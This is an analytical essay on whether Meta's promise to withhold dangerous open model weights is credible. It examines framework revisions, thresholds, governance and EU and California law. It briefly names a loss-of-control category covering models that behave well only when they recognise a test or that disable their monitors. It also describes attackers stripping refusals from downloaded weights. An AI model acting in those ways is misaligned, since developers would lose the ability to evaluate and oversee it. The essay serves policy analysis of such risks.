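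The 2026 version is better on this point. A model now counts as high risk if it would be "a material factor" in a disaster. Meta also considers whether the disaster would be possible without any general-purpose AI, so it can no longer use a rival's model as an excuse. But in Meta's experiments on how much a model helps people, the comparison group can still use existing AI models, so a new model appears to add less as the existing ones become more dangerous.

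Meta also added a risk category for loss of control, which includes models that behave well only when they recognise a test and models that disable the systems monitoring them. When Patel asked in 2024 about a model that lied to its developers, Zuckerberg had talked mostly about errors and misinformation.

Meta made it easier for a model to count as dangerous but also relaxed the consequences. The heading for critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 version also called for Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, after which it could presumably release the model. The change for critical models matters more, because Meta replaced a clear instruction to stop with a judgement about "acceptable levels", although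 elsewhere the document requires the risk to be moderate or lower.

The new version is dated April 7, 2026, a day before Meta launched Muse Spark, which the company had rated high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Although the timing looks bad, the 2025 version would probably have allowed the launch too, because Meta kept the weights private and judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

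### Can outsiders tell when the promise applies?

A founder's promise to withhold dangerous weights is easier to believe if outsiders can tell when it applies, the founder would lose something by breaking it, someone can enforce it, and the founder can't rewrite it.

In 2024 outsiders had no way to check the promise, because it depended on whether Meta felt a release was irresponsible. The 2025 framework described the dangers but gave no test scores that would rule out a release. Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation wasn't yet good enough to set definitive numbers, which was a fair point at the time.

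In 2026 Meta published some numerical thresholds for cybersecurity and biology. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its cybersecurity risk moderate or lower. A model that does better counts as high risk until it has gone through harder tests. As an example for biology, Meta said it would accept a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when the requests use known tricks to get around its safeguards.

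A 40% refusal rate would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of getting through, three attempts give about a 94% chance of getting at least one answer. On a downloaded copy, nobody would notice the repeated attempts, and the attacker could remove the refusals entirely.

The framework's most useful safeguard addresses this problem. Meta says that before publishing a model's weights, it will train the model further on dangerous subjects to find out how capable it could become, and will consider attackers who can do the same. If Meta applies this strictly, refusals that an attacker can remove won't count as a safeguard, and the policy will match the rule Zuckerberg's answers implied in 2024.

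Other developers use similar standards for biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Meta, found that most published thresholds differ only slightly and concern whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, make or use a biological weapon. An outside evaluator could therefore apply much the same test to every lab, though someone would still have to decide what "significantly" means.

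Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can repeat Meta's tests, so Meta would run a serious risk of embarrassment if it lied about the results. But this check is possible only after Meta publishes the weights. If Meta withholds a model, outsiders can't examine it to confirm that danger was the reason.

Meta has promised to publish a safety report with each major release and to update it promptly if a model goes from closed to open. It set no deadline for the update, and it published Muse Spark Open's weights before the full report.

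### Who could enforce it, and who can rewrite it?

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, runs the lab that builds Meta's models and also oversees the process for deciding whether they are safe. The director of alignment and risk assesses the models under Wang's supervision. Wang reports to Zuckerberg, so the people responsible for applying Zuckerberg's promise all work for him.

Employees can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. However, the reports go to Wang and the director as well as an internal governance team, so a complaint that Wang had approved a dangerous release would reach Wang.

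The framework sets no penalty for breaking it. If people found out about a breach, Meta could still lose customers and researchers, and lose in court, and a founder who cares about his reputation would not ignore that. But they might find out only after someone had been harmed, and Meta could argue that its experts had made an honest mistake.

Meta can also rewrite the rules, and in 2025 it described how doing so could lower a model's risk rating. If a model seemed able to carry out a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles to the disaster. If it found one, it would add the obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again. Meta wrote that the model's rating could then drop from critical to high. This has some logic, because help with one step of an attack may be useless if the attacker can't manage the next. But a company that wants to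 finish an expensive model has a strong reason to find such an obstacle.

Meta dropped that procedure in 2026 but can still reassess models under revised rules. Wang and the director of alignment and risk confirm each revision, and Meta has promised to publish its reasons. That makes it harder to weaken the rules quietly. By October, Meta was citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" when it released Muse Spark Open. This was the policy's third name in 20 months, and it is unclear whether the thresholds changed too.

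### Why a sincere founder might still release too much

Suppose Zuckerberg fully intends to keep his promise. He still has to decide how much risk is too much. If he considers only Meta's interests, he should release a model when

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is Meta's benefit from the release, *p* is the probability that the release causes a disaster, and *L* is what Meta would lose in that disaster. However bad the disaster, *L* can't exceed what Meta is worth.

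Suppose a release would earn Meta $6 billion and a disaster would cost it $1.2 trillion (both figures are invented). Meta would profit on average from the release if the probability of disaster were below 6/1,200, or one in 200.

Suppose the model is worth another $18 billion to its users, and a disaster would do $10.8 trillion of damage outside Meta. Including Meta's own gains and losses, the total benefit is $24 billion and the total loss is $12 trillion, so the release is worthwhile overall only if the probability of disaster is below one in 500. If that probability is between one in 500 and one in 200, Meta gains on average from a release that leaves the world worse off.

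If the risk is one in 250, for example, Meta gains $1.2 billion on average ($6 billion minus an expected loss of $4.8 billion), while the world loses $24 billion. A chief executive could look at Meta's gains and losses and honestly believe the model was safe enough to release.

Zuckerberg may well care about more than Meta's finances. But even if he counts everyone's losses, he has to estimate how likely they are, and nobody knows how to do that well. If the true probability is one in 250 and he thinks it is one in 1,000, he will release the model in good faith. He told Patel that he didn't think runaway AI was very likely, and he has spent years arguing that open models make people safer. Someone with those views will tend to make low estimates.

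The inequality also leaves out the possibility of waiting, which matters because Meta can't take the weights back once it publishes them. Suppose three more months of testing would cost Meta $1 billion of its benefit but would reveal three quarters of the dangers in time to avoid them. The chance of disaster would fall from one in 250 to one in 1,000. Meta's expected gain would rise from $1.2 billion to about $3.8 billion, so it should wait even if it cares only about itself.

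### What his control adds and takes away

Zuckerberg's voting control makes it easier for him to delay releasing a model, because investors can't force him to publish it or fire him for giving up $1 billion to test it.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects him from shareholder pressure, but that protection matters little for open weights, because investors have shown little interest in making Meta give its models away. They would generally make more money if Meta kept the weights private and sold access. His independence would help more if shareholders were pressing him to launch a closed model before it was ready.

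The same control also means that nobody inside Meta can hold Zuckerberg to his word. A king who can cancel his own debts has trouble borrowing, even if he is honest, because lenders worry about what he will do when money is short. The public has the same reason to worry about what Zuckerberg will do if Meta falls behind again and publishing a powerful model looks like the way to recover.

Zuckerberg could also sincerely change his mind. He told Patel that nobody should be dogmatic about AI and that he would consider each release as it came. By July 2025 he was promising to be careful about what Meta released openly, and a year later he was warning against withholding capabilities. Anyone who inherits his control will also not have made the promise.

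Overall, Zuckerberg's control of Meta makes his promise to withhold dangerous weights less reliable. It protects him from pressure that investors aren't applying, and it takes away other people's power to stop him from breaking his word.

### Has Meta ever withheld a model because it was too dangerous?

Meta doesn't appear to have withheld any model's weights solely because the model crossed one of the company's thresholds. The first Muse Spark comes closest, but Meta had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold its weights.

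Wang has since said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta is keeping the weights of Muse Wonder, its best model, private. If it withholds the weights of every leading model regardless of test results, its safety thresholds will rarely determine whether it releases them.

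The thresholds matter more for older models, which Meta has less commercial reason to protect. Muse Spark Open is the only large one it has published under the new policy. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open models released in July and August. Publishing it wasn't a hard case, because an attacker who wanted the most capable open model would have downloaded one of those instead.

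Lambert thought the extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open had probably lowered the model's score by about one point on a widely used index of AI capability. Meta was therefore willing to accept a slightly worse model for the sake of safety. That deserves some credit, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release.

Muse Wonder could provide a better test of the promise. Once Meta has replaced it with a stronger model, Meta will have less to lose commercially by publishing its weights. If Meta still keeps them private and publishes test results showing why, people will have good reason to believe the promise. If Meta publishes the weights, its rating of the model without safeguards will show how seriously it took the thresholds.

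### Waiting for harmful examples

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, published by Meta, makes the promise harder to believe when it comes to biological weapons. He argues that this risk calls for humility because few precedents show how likely it is. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He writes that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", the strategy should change to reduce the risk.

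He is right that most criminals want money and that a biological attack is a poor way to get it, but the people who have tried to commit mass murder usually had other motives. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo. It had plenty of money and wanted to kill people, but nobody is known to have died, partly because it used a vaccine strain. A lack of skill has helped keep such attacks rare. A very capable model could supply that skill, so decades without a disaster are less reassuring than they seem.

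Waiting for examples of harm can work when people use a closed chatbot to write scams, because its developer can change it after the first cases. But if attackers used a model with published weights in a biological attack, the developer could only withhold its next model. The attackers, and anyone they inspired, would still have the published one.

The evidence would also arrive late. Suppose, to invent some figures again, that a group needs 18 months to turn a model's advice into an attack, and that Meta publishes a stronger model every six months. By the time of the first attack, Meta would have released three more models, all better at helping the next group.

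Meta's framework takes the opposite approach. It covers only disasters whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company promises to test models for those risks before releasing them. If Zuckerberg follows the framework, Meta should withhold a dangerous model even though nobody has yet used one to kill people, but it might release the model if he follows this passage of the essay.

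The two can be reconciled if he meant only that governments and labs should tighten their policies further after an attack. He says labs should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and suggests that governments control dangerous materials more tightly and approve new treatments faster. These are sensible ideas, and tighter control of materials would help whatever Meta did with its weights. But he remains wary of restrictions, and writes that faster scientific progress is the long-term answer. He doesn't name any biological capability that Meta would refuse to publish.

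### Which outside rules would make the promise firmer?

The European Union has the strongest legal power over Meta's releases. Its AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whether or not they publish the weights. According to Kitson, the European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $6 billion.

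A fine of that size could change the earlier calculation. Let *F* be the fine and *q* the probability that Meta has to pay it for releasing a model without dealing with its risks. Meta should now release only if

*B* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *F*

With the same invented figures and a 50% chance of a $6 billion fine, the expected fine is $3 billion, which lowers the highest risk Meta would accept from one in 200 to one in 400. If the fine were certain, it would cancel the whole benefit of the release. The law has this effect only if Meta expects the Commission to enforce it.

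Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with these duties, but Meta refused. The duties still apply to Meta, though it has to show compliance in another way. Signing would give the Commission more specific promises to enforce. Meta could also try to keep a model out of Europe, as it did by excluding Europeans from the licences of some Llama models, but copies of the weights would still reach Europe.

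In the United States, California has done the most to make companies follow their own safety policies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days, and they can't make materially false statements about whether they are following the framework. Several of Meta's additions in April 2026, including the whistleblower protections and the promise to justify revisions, closely match the law, so the law has probably already had some effect.

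California's law addresses two of the promise's weaknesses, because the state attorney general can enforce it and Meta can't rewrite its framework in secret. But developers still choose their own thresholds and can loosen them if they explain why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Meta took in every three minutes in 2025. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. Both laws could be vulnerable, because Trump ordered the Justice Department that month to challenge state AI laws in court.

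A stronger law would require an outside evaluator to approve the release of weights for any model above a certain capability threshold. The evaluator would need to test the model with its safeguards removed, and someone other than Meta would have to set the threshold. This would delay some harmless releases, and a cautious evaluator might block models whose benefits were worth the risk. These drawbacks are easier to accept for weights than for a closed model, because a mistaken release of weights, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be reversed.

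Zuckerberg could make a promise to withhold dangerous weights harder to break by writing it into Meta's charter. The charter could require an outside evaluator's approval before the company published the weights of a frontier model, and it could require a separate vote of the Class A shareholders to repeal that rule. He couldn't win such a vote with his Class B shares. The charter could also take away some of his extra votes if he ignored the rule, much as his agreement with Meta does if he sells certain shares. He would have to consent to these changes, since nobody can change the charter without his votes.
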